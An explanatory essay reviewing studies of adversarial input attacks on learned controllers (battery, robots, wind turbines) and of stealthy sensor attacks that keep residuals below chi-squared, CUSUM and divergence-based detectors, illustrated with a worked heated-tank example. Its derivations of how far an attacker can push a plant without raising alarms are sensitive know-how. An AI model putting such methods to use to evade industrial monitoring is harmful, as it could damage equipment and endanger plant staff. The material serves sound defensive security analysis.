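In *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah (2024) measured how fragile some learned controllers are by attacking ones that set when a house's battery charges and discharges. The house is simulated, but its 31 inputs come from a year of recorded data. They include outdoor temperature, sunshine, electricity prices, several forecasts and the charge left in the battery. The attacker can rewrite the inputs and, in the main tests, has a copy of the network's weights.

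Each score is the house's electricity consumption divided by its consumption with no learned controller, so a score above 1 means the house would be better off without the controller. Without an attack, a controller that chose among 20 fixed levels of charging and discharging scored 0.88, a saving of 12%.

Two attacks tried to make this controller choose any action other than its normal one, using the smallest possible errors. They changed about 99% of its actions, but consumption rose only to 0.91 under one attack and 0.93 under the other. The controller often charged the battery only slightly more or less than it should have, and still saved electricity.

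Broda-Milian and colleagues then trained a second agent to pick the most wasteful action at each step, and looked for errors that would make the controller take that action. Consumption rose to 3.27. However, the errors were about ten times larger, with temperature readings off by several degrees at every step. The researchers judged the attack obvious from the data.

Their own method, the bifurcation attack, falls between these. It is meant to turn charging into discharging or the reverse, by any amount. They compared it with a direct attack on the output, using ε = 0.05, and included a controller that could choose any level in a continuous range.

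| Controller | Attack | Decisions reversed | Consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | Direct | 27% | 1.02 |
| Continuous | Bifurcation | 95.7% | 1.24 |
| Discrete | Direct | 4.2% | 0.89 |
| Discrete | Bifurcation | 26.1% | 0.96 |

Harm followed the share of reversed decisions much more closely than the share of changed actions. The two controllers in the table performed almost equally well without an attack, but the same attacker with the same budget did more damage to one than to the other. The difference, 1.24 − 0.96 = 0.28, or 28% of what the house would use with no learned controller, is close to a measurement of added risk. This is fairly good evidence that fragility can matter when the attacker is limited to small errors around the true value.

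The continuous range of actions seems to cause the fragility. A continuous controller trained with the same algorithm as the discrete one was still fragile. The comparison is imperfect, because that controller needed 80 times as many training runs and a different reward function to perform as well.

The battery may also be more exposed than the tank because its inputs include the weather and the price of electricity, which don't depend on what the battery does. If the attacker falsifies them, nothing in the loop corrects the controller.

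A real attacker may not keep to the error budget. Broda-Milian and colleagues assume that the attacker can write to the controller's inputs, and they limit the errors so that the attack is hard to detect. They argue that this access is easier to get than control of the controller, and that false inputs could hide the cause of the damage. But the 3.27 result came from an attack on the discrete controller, so that controller's robustness does not protect the house from an attacker who is willing to be noticed.

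The attack did much less damage when it was made stealthy. The stealthy version cut ε to 0.03 for most inputs, left the clock and solar generation unchanged, and kept every value within its usual range. Keeping values within range alone removed more than a third of the damage. The stealthy attack raised consumption by about 0.09 and 0.10 for the two continuous controllers and by 0.025 for the discrete one. Its false inputs passed a statistical comparison with the real ones, but their step-to-step changes did not.

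An attacker without the network's weights can train an imitation of it on recorded inputs and actions. An attack using such an imitation and the bifurcation method eliminated the discrete controller's savings at an ε of about 0.13 and the original continuous controller's at about 0.06. Random errors had no significant effect at any size tested, up to 0.2.

The researchers also trained a discrete controller against an adversary that was learning to attack it. This reduced the extra consumption from every attack they tried, but the controller used more electricity in normal operation. It also used more than the ordinary controller when both faced the weaker attacks, which only tried to change the controller's actions. The researchers don't recommend this training in general against attackers who have the weights, but they think it could make sense for a large storage facility whose consumption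 affects the grid.

These results are from 2024 and cover standard algorithms on one house, so newer controllers may be more or less fragile. The study also did not test a conventional battery controller on the same false inputs, so it shows that one network can be riskier than another, but not that either is riskier than simple charging rules.

### Robots with safety limits

In the battery study, harm means wasted electricity. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) instead measured breaches of safety limits. They attacked controllers trained with penalties for unsafe behaviour as well as rewards for the task.

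Their attacker has no access to the controller's weights and never tests inputs on it beforehand. It uses 20 recordings of normal, safe runs and a simulator for the same task to train a substitute controller, a model of how the robot moves, and a score meant to separate safe situations from others. It then computes errors within ε that should lead the robot towards an unsafe situation. Recordings of a different safe controller doing the same task worked about as well. If this carries over to industry, an attacker might need only a plant's historical data and a reasonable simulator, a much weaker requirement than having a copy of the network.

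In a simulated driving task, the attack raised the average number of steps over the speed limit from 0.01 to 11.93 per run at the largest budget, while the driving reward fell only from 256.5 to 246.7. An operator who monitored only how well the car did its task would have seen almost nothing wrong. Plant staff would have the same problem if they judged a learned controller by output or energy use while the attack pushed a pressure towards its limit.

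Counts of unsafe steps can also mislead. In one drone task, larger errors ended almost every run early, so the total number of unsafe steps fell even though the drone was unsafe for a larger share of each run. Random errors were more harmful than in the battery study. The computed errors did more damage than random ones in 12 of 15 combinations of task and budget.

Fan and colleagues also ran the attack on a small wheeled robot driving round an indoor track. With ε = 0.1, the robot left the track in 17 of 19 runs. It stayed on the track in all 5 runs with random errors of the same size and all 20 runs with no attack. This is strong evidence that small, well-chosen errors can cause physical failures that tests with ordinary noise don't reveal.

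This robot is very different from a chemical plant, though. Its controller receives 130 inputs, 128 of which are a compressed version of a camera image. The attacker changes those numbers inside the software rather than fooling the camera, so the perturbation budget is again a research convention. The robot can leave its track within seconds, whereas a large tank may take hours to overheat and may have PID loops and a shutdown system. The study also doesn't test a conventional controller, so it measures the harm from an attack but not the added risk of using a learned controller.

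In one of the paper's smaller results, cars trained with a different algorithm drove more slowly, further below their speed limit. They had no violations with ε up to 0.1. At 0.2 they had between 29 and 68, compared with 257 for the ordinary controller. This result probably does apply to industrial plants. How much harm a small error does depends partly on how close to its limits a system normally runs, and operators can change that even if the network stays just as fragile.

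Training controllers to withstand small input errors gave mixed results. One method penalises the controller during training when such errors change its actions. The best version cut the safety cost on one car task from 96.8 to 0.8, but protected controllers performed worse, with a return without attack of 553 instead of 1,137 on a drone task. Training against attacks helped somewhat on the car task but worsened results on the drone task.

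### Tests on industrial plants

Wind farms are closer to the process industries. *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (Quick, Nilsen and colleagues, 2026) simulates two turbines, one behind the other. A learned controller turns them slightly away from the wind so that the front turbine's wake slows the rear one less. A learned adversary falsifies the readings of wind speed, wind direction, turbine angle and power. In the worst case, one controller produced 39% less power than turbines that faced the wind. After repeated rounds of training against new adversaries, the best controller produced 7.9% more than that baseline in its worst case.

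The errors in this test were large. The true wind direction varied over a range of only 6 degrees, but the adversary could shift the reading by 10 degrees either way. It could also change a wind speed of 6 to 7 metres per second by up to 4 metres per second. The result may reflect bad information more than fragility, since any controller that relied on those readings would be badly misled.

Quick and colleagues included a conventional controller, which chooses the angles by running a model of the wakes. At worst, false readings could make it lose its advantage over turbines that face the wind. The harm was limited because the researchers corrupted only the model's inputs and let the turbines keep using the true wind direction as their reference. They note that if the false readings had reached that reference too, the turbines could have turned all the way round. So the conventional controller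 was safer because it had an uncorrupted measurement and a limit on its actions, and a learned controller could have both.

*Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026) trains a power-grid voltage controller on worst-case false readings, but only after the controller has learned normal operation. The stated aim is to keep the errors within realistic bounds.

No test from 2025 or 2026 seems to isolate what small input errors do to a learned controller in a chemical, water or heating plant, though several come near it. In *The Dark Side of Digital Twins* (2025), Homaei, González Morales and colleagues attacked a neural network with small computed errors, but the network forecasts water demand for a Spanish supply system rather than controlling it. *Process Resilience under Optimal Data Injection Attacks* (2025) uses measures from information theory to study false data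 in chemical processes, but is not about fragile networks. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) puts a neural controller in charge of a simulated chemical reactor, but the disturbance it bounds is to the reactor's concentrations. The closest is probably *A Robust Reinforcement Learning Control Method for Uncertain Process Industry* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which bases a control method on adversarial perturbations limited by knowledge of the process.

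A direct test would not be difficult to set up in simulation. It would run a learned controller and a well-tuned conventional one on the same plant, let the same attacker add sensor errors up to the same small limit against both, and measure how far the plant's temperatures and pressures moved. Repeating the test with random errors of the same size would show how much of the damage came from the attacker's choice of errors.

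## How an alarm threshold limits false readings

A plant has no record of the true temperature to check its thermometer against, so an anomaly detector compares each reading with a model's prediction. To avoid alarms, an attacker therefore has to keep false readings close to the predictions, but not necessarily close to the true temperature. The model bases its predictions partly on past readings, so false readings can move later predictions away from the true temperature.

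### Predictions, residuals and tests

The detector's model first predicts the next measurement. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, describe two common kinds of model. An autoregressive model extrapolates from recent measurements alone. A state-space model also uses the commands sent to the actuators, so it can predict that a tank's level will rise after an inlet valve opens.

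The detector then subtracts the prediction from the reported measurement to get the residual, written r(k) from here on, although earlier formulas used r for the reading. Residuals are rarely zero even without an attack, because sensors are noisy and models are imperfect.

Finally, a test decides whether the residual is large enough for an alarm. A memoryless test looks only at the present step. With one sensor, it can simply raise an alarm when |r| passes a threshold. With several, engineers often use the chi-squared test, which raises an alarm when

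z = rᵀΣ⁻¹r > α

Here r is the list of residuals, and Σ describes how much they normally vary and how they vary together. The test scales the residuals by their normal variation before squaring and adding them, so a noisy sensor needs a larger residual to cause an alarm. Hashemi, Murguia and Ruths call this test by far the most common choice in research in *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017).

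Other tests have memory. The best known is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM:

S(k+1) = max(0, S(k) + |r(k)| − b)

The detector raises an alarm when S passes a threshold and then resets S to zero. Engineers set b a little above the usual size of |r|, so S stays near zero in normal operation but grows if the residuals remain slightly too large. A moving-average test instead adds up the residuals over a fixed number of recent steps. *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (Anand, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) lists both tests, along with one that compares the whole distribution of recent residuals with the normal one.

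Urbina and colleagues found that the great majority of earlier studies used memoryless tests. CUSUM has spread slowly in some fields, and *Breaking the Flow and the Bank* (2025) still describes its use in water distribution networks as relatively limited.

### How far the prediction can drift

Suppose the heated tank has a detector with this model:

x̂(k+1) = 0.9x̂(k) + 0.1u(k) + 0.5r(k)

Here x̂ is the model's estimate of the tank's temperature, r is the residual (the reading minus x̂), and an alarm sounds when |r| is above 1. The first two terms copy the tank's own behaviour, and the last corrects the estimate by half the residual. When the readings are accurate, any gap between the estimate and the true temperature shrinks to 0.4 of its size at each step.

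An attacker who controls the thermometer and knows the model can choose the residual. Reporting x̂ − 1 at every step, for example, never causes an alarm. Let the hidden error d be the true temperature minus the estimate. Subtracting the model's equation from the tank's gives

d(k+1) = 0.9d(k) − 0.5r(k)

The heater command u cancels out because the tank and the model both receive it. The hidden error therefore depends only on the residuals the attacker chooses, so it is the same for the low-gain, high-gain and integral controllers. The controller can still affect how warm the tank gets, since the true temperature is x̂ + d and the controller influences x̂.

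If r is −1 at every step, d rises towards 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5 °C. No sequence of silent residuals can push d above 5 °C, because if the hidden error is at most 5 °C at one step, it is at most 0.9 × 5 + 0.5 = 5 °C at the next. The last column of the table shows the same attack when the factor is 1.1 instead of 0.9 in both the tank and the model.

| Step | Hidden error | Gap between reading and truth | Hidden error with 1.1 |
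|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 °C | 1.00 °C | 0.00 °C |
| 1 | 0.50 °C | 1.50 °C | 0.50 °C |
| 5 | 2.05 °C | 3.05 °C | 3.05 °C |
| 10 | 3.26 °C | 4.26 °C | 7.97 °C |
| 25 | 4.64 °C | 5.64 °C | 49.17 °C |
| Limit | 5 °C | 6 °C | None |

Each false reading is only 1 °C below the prediction, but it lowers the next prediction, which lets the attacker make the next false reading lower still. The reading ends up 6 °C below the true temperature without triggering an alarm. An attacker limited to readings within 1 °C of the true temperature could not create this gap.

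A factor of 1.1 could describe a tank containing a reaction that gives off more heat as it warms. With true readings, the model would still follow the temperature well. Under attack, once there is a hidden error, the attacker can report exactly what the model predicts while the error grows by a tenth at each step, without limit. Hashemi and colleagues derive the same kind of equation for general linear systems. They warn that such attacks can destabilise an unstable plant, and they restrict the rest of their analysis to stable plants.

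A water tank's level falls between these cases. It adds up inflow minus outflow, so its factor is exactly 1. A steady residual adds the same amount to the hidden error at every step, so the alarm threshold limits how fast the error grows but not how large it can become.

For a stable plant, the limit is proportional to the threshold. If the tank's alarm sounded at 0.5 instead of 1, the largest hidden error would be 2.5 °C. *Anomaly Detector Metrics for Sensor Data Attacks in Control Systems* (2018) reports a similar result for a broad class of detectors on linear systems where the attacker falsifies every sensor. The worst-case harm scales with a single value that depends on the number of sensors, the detector and its tuning, but not on how the plant behaves.

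The 5 °C limit also assumes that the model accounts for everything that affects the tank. The warm liquid from the earlier example would break this assumption. A true reading would be 1.2 °C above the prediction after one step and set off the alarm. If an attacker reports the predicted value instead, the alarm stays silent and the hidden error approaches 12 °C. If the attacker reports 1 °C below the prediction at every step, the error approaches 17 °C.

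The term u no longer cancels if the attacker also controls the heater, because the model then uses commands that the heater does not carry out. Urbina and colleagues note that an attacker who controls all sensors and actuators can drive a plant to any unsafe state while keeping the residuals at zero, apart from noise.

### False alarms and undetected damage

A lower threshold reduces how much an attacker can falsify readings without triggering an alarm, but ordinary noise then causes more alarms. Suppose thermometer noise makes the tank's normal residuals follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.4 °C. The table shows the effect of different thresholds.

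| Alarm threshold | Average steps between false alarms | Largest hidden error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 °C | 22 | 4 °C |
| 1.0 °C | 81 | 5 °C |
| 1.2 °C | 370 | 6 °C |
| 1.6 °C | 15,800 | 8 °C |

Doubling the threshold makes false alarms about 700 times rarer but only doubles the largest error an attacker can hide. An operator who is tired of false alarms and has never seen an attack will probably accept that tradeoff.

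Urbina and colleagues evaluate a detector by plotting the largest deviation that an undetected attacker can cause per unit of time against the average time between false alarms. One detector is better than another if it allows less deviation for the same time between false alarms. They argue that the usual measure, the share of attacks caught at a given rate of false alarms, is useless against an attacker who knows the model, the test and the threshold, because the attacker will adapt to them and no attacks will be caught.

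The researchers applied this measure to a room-sized water treatment plant built for experiments. One stage of the plant keeps the water's pH near 7 by switching an acid pump on and off. A pH below 5 would damage filter membranes, pipes and sensor probes. When they crudely faked a high pH so that the pump kept running, both a memoryless test and CUSUM raised alarms. An attacker who adapted to the detector could still push the pH below 5 without raising an alarm. This took less than 3 minutes when the detector used a linear model, and more than 5 minutes when it used the most detailed nonlinear model.

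In another stage, the attacker tried to make a tank overflow by reporting a level that rose more slowly than the real one. The plant closes the inlet when the reported level reaches 0.8 metres, and the tank overflows at 1.1 metres, so the attacker had to hide 0.3 metres of water. The researchers ran 20 undetected attacks that lasted 40 minutes on average. The memoryless test prevented an overflow only at very low thresholds, which caused many false alarms. CUSUM prevented it with about one false alarm every 170 minutes.

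This is good evidence for tests with memory because it comes from real pumps and water. The false-alarm figure is less certain because it was measured over only eight hours of normal operation, which would contain about three false alarms at that rate. However, CUSUM also did better on data recorded at a large US water utility and, except at very low thresholds, in a simulated power grid.

CUSUM helps because the most damaging attack on a memoryless test repeats the same residual. Against CUSUM, an attacker can raise the running sum to the threshold once, but after that cannot keep the residuals above b without setting off an alarm. If the tank used CUSUM with b = 0.4 and a threshold of 2, a steady attack could hide only 2 °C, and a final burst could raise that to 3 °C. False alarms would come several hundred steps apart, by a rough calculation that treats successive residuals as independent.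 A memoryless test with a similar false-alarm rate would let an attacker hide about 6 °C.

CUSUM can miss a brief spike. In *Optimization-based attack against control systems with CUSUM-based anomaly detection*, Gualandi, Maggio and Papadopoulos simulated a mass on a spring and searched for the false readings that would move it furthest without triggering a CUSUM alarm. The strongest attack made the controller push the mass at its natural frequency, so the swings built up over 550 steps. It also produced short spikes in the residual, which would have triggered a memoryless test with a threshold of 1 after 2.3 seconds. A milder version of the attack passed both tests. An engineer can therefore restrict an attacker further by running both tests at once.

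Another option is to check whether the residuals look random. Normal residuals fall on both sides of zero, whereas the attack on the tank keeps them all at −1. According to *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2020), an attacker facing such a check does best by pushing the residual to the threshold as often as possible and keeping the rest just on the other side of zero. If the check required equal numbers of positive and negative residuals, the tank's average hidden error would fall from 5 to about 2.5 °C.

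### What counts as stealthy

An attack that passes one test may fail another, so researchers have defined stealth in several ways. The simplest definition is that the attack causes no alarms. Hashemi and colleagues call this a zero-alarm attack and point out that the lack of alarms may itself look odd. With a threshold of 1, noise in the tank's thermometer would normally cause about 12 alarms in 1,000 steps, and an operator might notice if they stopped.

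Hashemi and colleagues call an attack hidden if it causes alarms at the normal rate. Such an attack can do much more damage, because a threshold test treats all residuals above the threshold alike, so about once in 81 steps the attacker can report any value the channel will carry. On the tank, a single residual of −40 would add 20 °C to the hidden error. Hashemi and colleagues conclude that the states a hidden attack can reach are unbounded. In practice, such a reading would set off the tank's limit alarm and a CUSUM alarm, so the result is mainly a warning against relying on one threshold.

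A stricter definition requires that no possible test can reliably tell the attack from normal operation. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ:

D(P‖Q) = average of log[P(data)/Q(data)] over data drawn from P

Here P gives the probability of each possible record of the plant's data under attack, and Q gives the probability of the same record in normal operation. The divergence is zero only when P and Q are the same, in which case no test can detect the attack better than guessing.

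Suppose the attacker shifts the tank's average residual by 0.1 °C and imitates the usual noise. At a threshold of 1, the alarm rate rises only from 1.2% to 1.5% of steps. But each step adds 0.1²/(2 × 0.4²), or about 0.03, to the divergence, which reaches about 3 after 100 steps. If normal residuals are independent, the average of 100 has a standard error of only 0.04 °C, so a 0.1 °C shift is fairly easy to detect. The attacker risks detection to hide an error of only 0.5 °C.

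Definitions differ in how much evidence they let the attacker leave. Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta (2017), in *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems*, call an attack strictly stealthy if no detector is more likely to raise an alarm under attack than in normal operation. Their weaker version, ε-stealthiness, limits how quickly a defender can drive the false-alarm probability towards zero by collecting more data, while still catching most attacks. (Their attacker changes commands to the actuators instead of sensor readings, but the definition applies to both.)

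A limit on the divergence per step still lets the total grow for as long as the attack lasts. *Resiliency of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2022) points out that a defender may therefore detect the attack eventually. That paper and *Vulnerability Analysis of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy False Data Injection Attacks* define stealthy attacks more strictly, requiring that even the best detector's advantage over guessing stay below ε however long the attack continues.

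Milošević, Sandberg and Johansson (2018), in *Estimating the Impact of Cyber-Attack Strategies for Stochastic Control Systems*, instead limit the average divergence per step over a fixed period. They argue that this suits an attacker who does not know which detector the plant uses. *Path Integral Methods for Synthesizing and Preventing Stealthy Attacks* (2025) also uses the divergence, because the error rates of the best possible test are generally hard to calculate, but warns that it may be a poor measure of stealth over short periods.

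Even strict stealth allows large errors. If the attacker replaces each of the tank's readings with the model's prediction plus freshly generated noise of the usual kind, the plant's data have exactly the distribution they would have in normal operation, so the divergence is zero. Warm liquid could then overheat the tank, and no test of those data could reveal it. On the tank with a factor of 1.1, the attacker would not have to wait for warm liquid, because the slightest hidden error would grow by itself.

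### Visible small errors and invisible large ones

*Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) applied the same idea to learned agents. Ordinary attacks limit only the size of each error, whereas illusory attacks limit the KL divergence between the observations and actions in a whole attacked run and those in a normal one. If the divergence is zero, the researchers call the attack perfect.

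Their simplest example has one step and two possible starting states. The first state occurs a third of the time and the second two thirds. The agent must choose the action that suits the state, and without an attack its average reward is 1. An attacker who always reports the wrong state cuts this to 0, but the agent then observes the first state two thirds of the time, which reveals the attack over many runs. A perfect illusory attacker misreports the first state every time and the second state half the time. The agent then observes each state as often as it should, and its average reward is 1/6, only slightly more than under the detectable attack.

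Franzmeyer and colleagues then tested four simulated control tasks. Their detector combined a learned model of normal behaviour with CUSUM, and they tuned it to raise a false alarm in 3% of normal runs. The table gives the share of runs with an alarm, with the agent's average reward in brackets. The limits apply to the combined size of the errors at each step, measured on scaled observations.

| Task | No attack | Ordinary attack, limit 0.05 | Illusory attack, limit 0.2 | Perfect illusory attack, limit 1 |
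|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging pendulum | 3.2% (−189) | 76.3% (−797) | 3.6% (−980) | 3.0% (−1,205) |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 3.2% (500) | 80.5% (9) | 3.7% (11) | 3.1% (30) |
| Two-legged runner | 3.1% (2,595) | 100% (−1,571) | 0% (−241) | 2.9% (6) |
| One-legged hopper | 2.8% (958) | 87.4% (144) | 1.6% (−261) | 3.1% (679) |

The detector caught the ordinary attack in most runs, even though that attack stayed within the smallest limit. The perfect attack had a limit 20 times as large, yet the alarm rate was about the same as with no attack. A second kind of ordinary attack on the balanced pole, also limited to 0.05, reduced the reward by only 3%, from 500 to 485, but set off the alarm in 87% of runs.

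An ordinary attack picks errors for their effect on the agent, so even small errors can make successive observations physically inconsistent. The perfect attack begins by reporting a mirror image of the true starting state, such as a pole leaning left instead of right. It then reports the observations that the agent's actions would have produced from that false state. Each observation is consistent with the previous one, even though all of them may be far from the truth.

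People also had trouble detecting illusory attacks. Franzmeyer and colleagues showed ten students short videos of the pendulum and the balanced pole and asked whether each system was the same as one they had seen working normally. The students marked 34% of the normal videos as different, 32% of those with illusory attacks, and more than 80% of those with ordinary attacks. This is weak evidence about experienced plant operators, because the students had only just learned what normal looks like and operators would also have other instruments to check.

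Under the perfect attack, the agent responds sensibly to a situation that does not exist. The attack therefore does not depend on fragility and would mislead any controller that relied on the same observations. The researchers did not test a conventional controller, but there is little reason to expect one to do better.

The attack would be harder in an industrial plant. Each simulated run starts in a new random state, so the attacker can substitute a different starting state before the agent has seen anything. A continuous process has usually been running for a long time before an attack begins, so the detector's model already has a good estimate of its state. The attacker must then gradually shift that estimate away from the true state or wait for a disturbance to hide.

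## How much the controller matters to an attacker who avoids alarms

On the tank, a silent attacker can build up a hidden error d of at most 5 °C, whichever controller runs the heater. The controller can still change the other part of the true deviation, the model's estimate x̂:

x = x̂ + d

To avoid an alarm, the attacker has to report a value within 1 °C of x̂, so any effect the controller has on x̂ shows in the reported data. Only d is hidden. The same is true of larger linear plants. In *On Reachable Sets of Hidden CPS Sensor Attacks*, Murguia and Ruths (2017) consider plants with any number of sensors, all controlled by the attacker, and derive an equation for the hidden error that has no controller term.

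### The same silent attack on three controllers

Suppose the attacker holds the residual at −1, so the thermometer always reports x̂ − 1. A controller with gain K then sets the heater to u = −K(x̂ − 1). With this command, the model's estimate settles at (K − 5)/(1 + K). Adding the hidden error of 5 °C gives

x = 6K/(1 + K)

The integral controller keeps adjusting the heater until the reading is zero. The estimate is then 1 °C and the true deviation 6 °C.

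| Controller | Reported deviation | Model's estimate | True deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low gain (K = 2) | −2.0 °C | −1.0 °C | 4.0 °C |
| High gain (K = 10) | −0.5 °C | 0.5 °C | 5.5 °C |
| Integral | 0.0 °C | 1.0 °C | 6.0 °C |

With the integral controller, the operators' screen shows a tank exactly at its setpoint.

The 6 in the formula is the gap in °C between the reading and the true temperature, the sum of 5 °C of hidden error and 1 °C of residual. An attacker whose readings had to stay within 1 °C of the true temperature could cause a steady deviation of only K/(1 + K), a sixth as much. As long as the heater stays within its range, no sequence of residuals that avoids an alarm pushes any of the three tanks further than a constant residual does.

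A hidden error does damage only if the controller acts on the readings. If the controller ignored the thermometer (K = 0), the estimate would sink to −5 °C while the tank stayed at its setpoint. The more strongly the controller acts on the readings, the closer the true deviation gets to 6 °C. The difference is modest for ordinary controllers. The high-gain controller allows a deviation about 1.5 °C larger than the low-gain one does, and slightly smaller than the integral one does.

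### A fragile network on the same tank

Now let a fragile network run the heater. On true readings it behaves like the low-gain controller, but a tiny, well-chosen change to its input can raise its output by up to W units. The attacker can then keep the residual very close to −1, which builds up the hidden error, and still steer the heater. The true deviation settles at

x = 4 + W/3

| Extra output W | Reported deviation | True deviation |
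|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 °C | 4 °C |
| 6 | 0 °C | 6 °C |
| 12 | 2 °C | 8 °C |
| 30 | 8 °C | 14 °C |

Each extra unit of output adds a third of a degree, the same rate as when the attacker had to keep the sensor readings close to the true temperature. A network whose output the attacker can shift by 6 units is no more dangerous here than the ordinary integral controller.

At W = 30 the reading reaches +8, the edge of the limit alarm, and the attacker can go no further in silence. This cap holds for any controller, even one that a 1 °C change in the reading can send to any output. The reading can be at most 8, the estimate at most 1 °C above the reading, and the true temperature at most 5 °C above the estimate:

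8 + 1 + 5 = 14 °C

Fragility therefore matters a great deal to this attacker. It can add as much as 10 °C of overheating compared with the low-gain controller, or 8 °C compared with the integral one. Without the limit alarm, a fragile enough network would let the attacker overheat the tank by the full 20 °C that the heater can cause. To reach 14 °C, though, the attacker needs a network that responds to very small changes in the reading. If steering the network required moving the reading back and forth across the whole allowed range, the residuals would partly cancel and less hidden error would build up.

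The range of readings that operators tolerate therefore limits what fragility can add. With a limit alarm at ±5 °C, the cap would fall from 14 to 11 °C. Normal operation would still stay within the alarm limits, since warm liquid pushes the tank only 4 °C above its setpoint under the low-gain controller.

The heater commands could also reveal the attack. In the last row of the table, the heater runs 14 units above its usual level while the thermometer reports a tank that is 8 °C too warm. Neither the low-gain nor the high-gain controller ever does this. The detector misses it because it checks whether the readings fit the commands, not whether the controller would send those commands. Suppose a second alarm rang whenever the heater ran above its usual level with the reading above the setpoint. The attacker could then add heat only while the reading was at or below the setpoint, when the true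 deviation is at most 6 °C. One step of full heat from there gives 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 20 = 7.4 °C, so the cap would fall from 14 to 7.4 °C. This alarm could ring falsely with an integral controller, whose running sum can keep the heater above its usual level for a while after the reading has passed the setpoint.

All these figures are for a linear, noise-free tank with no disturbances during the attack and a detector that knows the true heater command. They also depend on the attacker always knowing x̂, which is more difficult than it may seem.

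### Why better control can mean more exposure

The silent attack reverses the order in which the three controllers performed when warm liquid entered the tank.

| Controller | Final deviation with warm liquid, true readings | Final deviation under the silent attack |
|---|---|---|
| Low gain | 4.0 °C | 4.0 °C |
| High gain | 1.1 °C | 5.5 °C |
| Integral | 0.0 °C | 6.0 °C |

A controller with gain K reduces the deviation caused by a steady disturbance to 1/(1 + K) of what it would otherwise be, and it passes K/(1 + K) of a steady error in the reading into the tank's temperature. These fractions add up to 1, so a higher gain reduces the first by as much as it increases the second. A controller that holds the reported temperature accurately at the setpoint therefore also follows a false report accurately. Control engineers know this trade-off well, and it isn't specific to neural networks.

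An engineer may accept the integral controller's 6 °C in exchange for good control. The fragile network's extra output W can add a further 8 °C without improving control, since it leaves performance on true readings unchanged.

### Two heaters on a circuit board

In *Experimental evaluation of sensor attacks and defense mechanisms in feedback systems*, Umsonst and Sandberg (2021) used real hardware to test an attack that avoids alarms. Their device has two small electric heaters, close enough to warm each other, and a temperature sensor for each. A controller keeps both heaters at 40 °C.

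They compared two controllers, neither of which was learned. One was a linear-quadratic-Gaussian controller, a standard design that estimates the plant's state from noisy readings and then balances temperature errors against heating effort. The other was the same design with integral action added.

The attacker knows the plant model, the controller's design and the detector's settings, and can read and replace every measurement. It cannot see the controller's internal values, including the estimate x̂, so it must infer them from the readings before it changes any measurements. If the detector has a memory, the attacker must then infer what the memory contains. Only after this can it start the main attack, which lasted half an hour in the tests that compared controllers and detectors.

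Most runs used a detector that tracks a moving average of the residuals. The researchers also tried a memoryless chi-squared test with the controller that lacks integral action. They set both detectors' thresholds to give one false alarm every 20 steps on average, assuming ideal noise.

| Controller | Detector | Computed worst case | Measured rise | Did the attack set off alarms? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
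| No integral action | Moving average | 4.79 °C | 3.64 °C | No |
| Integral action | Moving average | 9.13 °C | 14.06 °C | Yes |
| No integral action | Chi-squared | 16.79 °C | about 18 °C | No |

Integral action almost doubled the computed worst case because the controller keeps adding up a steady false error. For the same reason, it raises the figure on the heated tank from 4 to 6 °C. But it also stopped the attacker from staying hidden. Past errors remain in the running sum, so an attacker who starts with the wrong value for it has no easy way to find the right one. The attacker's copy of the controller's internal values was almost perfect after five minutes without integral action, but still wrong after thirty with it, and the detector raised alarms before the main attack had begun. About 2.5 °C of the 14.06 °C rise came from this earlier stage.

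This protection may itself be fragile. The attack left little room for error because it aimed for the most damage the threshold would allow. On the heated tank, an attacker whose guess of x̂ might be wrong by up to 0.3 °C could aim for a residual of −0.7 instead of −1 and never set off the alarm. If the errors averaged out, the integral controller's tank would still end up 4.2 °C too warm, slightly more than the low-gain controller's tank under a perfect attack. Umsonst and Sandberg themselves warn that integral action could make matters worse if the attacker learned the controller's internal values some other way, perhaps by breaking into the computer that runs it.

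The choice of detector mattered more than the choice of controller. With the same controller and the same nominal rate of false alarms, the memoryless test allowed a rise about five times as large as the moving average did. Neither detector raised an alarm in those runs, but the output of both looked odd enough that an attentive operator might have noticed.

To defend the controller that had no integral action, the researchers added a little random noise to its internal values, which the attacker could not observe. The attacker's copy then never became accurate, and the chi-squared test, which had missed the attack before, raised an alarm almost immediately. The heater power became only slightly noisier in normal operation. The attack still heated the device by about 18 °C because nothing in the experiment responded to the alarm.

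This is the most relevant physical evidence for the tank example because the device is also a heating process that settles by itself, but it is a single desk-sized device, and the paper describes one run for each case. The result also suggests a risk from learned controllers that is unrelated to fragility. Many networks compute their output from the present inputs alone, so an attacker who had the weights and could write all the inputs would know every command. If such a network replaced an integral controller, the attacker would no longer have to guess the controller's running sum of past errors.

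### Choosing gains with an attacker in mind

Engineers can account for silent attacks when they design a controller. *Security Metrics of Networked Control Systems* (Murguia, Shames and colleagues, 2018) measures a plant's exposure by the set of states that an attacker can reach without causing an alarm. Its two metrics are the volume of this set and its distance from critical states, such as a pressure above a vessel's rating.

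The exact set of states that a silent attack can reach is usually too hard to compute, so the paper uses an ellipsoid that encloses it. If the ellipsoid stays clear of the critical states, no silent attack can reach them. If it overlaps them, an attack may still be unable to reach them, because the ellipsoid is larger than the true set. In the paper's example with three sensors, the ellipsoid for an attacker who falsifies all three extends far into the critical region.

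They then choose the controller, the estimator and the alarm test together, searching for the combination that gives the smallest ellipsoid while guaranteeing a required level of performance when there is no attack. Without that requirement, the best gain for the heated tank would be zero, and warm liquid would then push the tank 12 °C above its setpoint.

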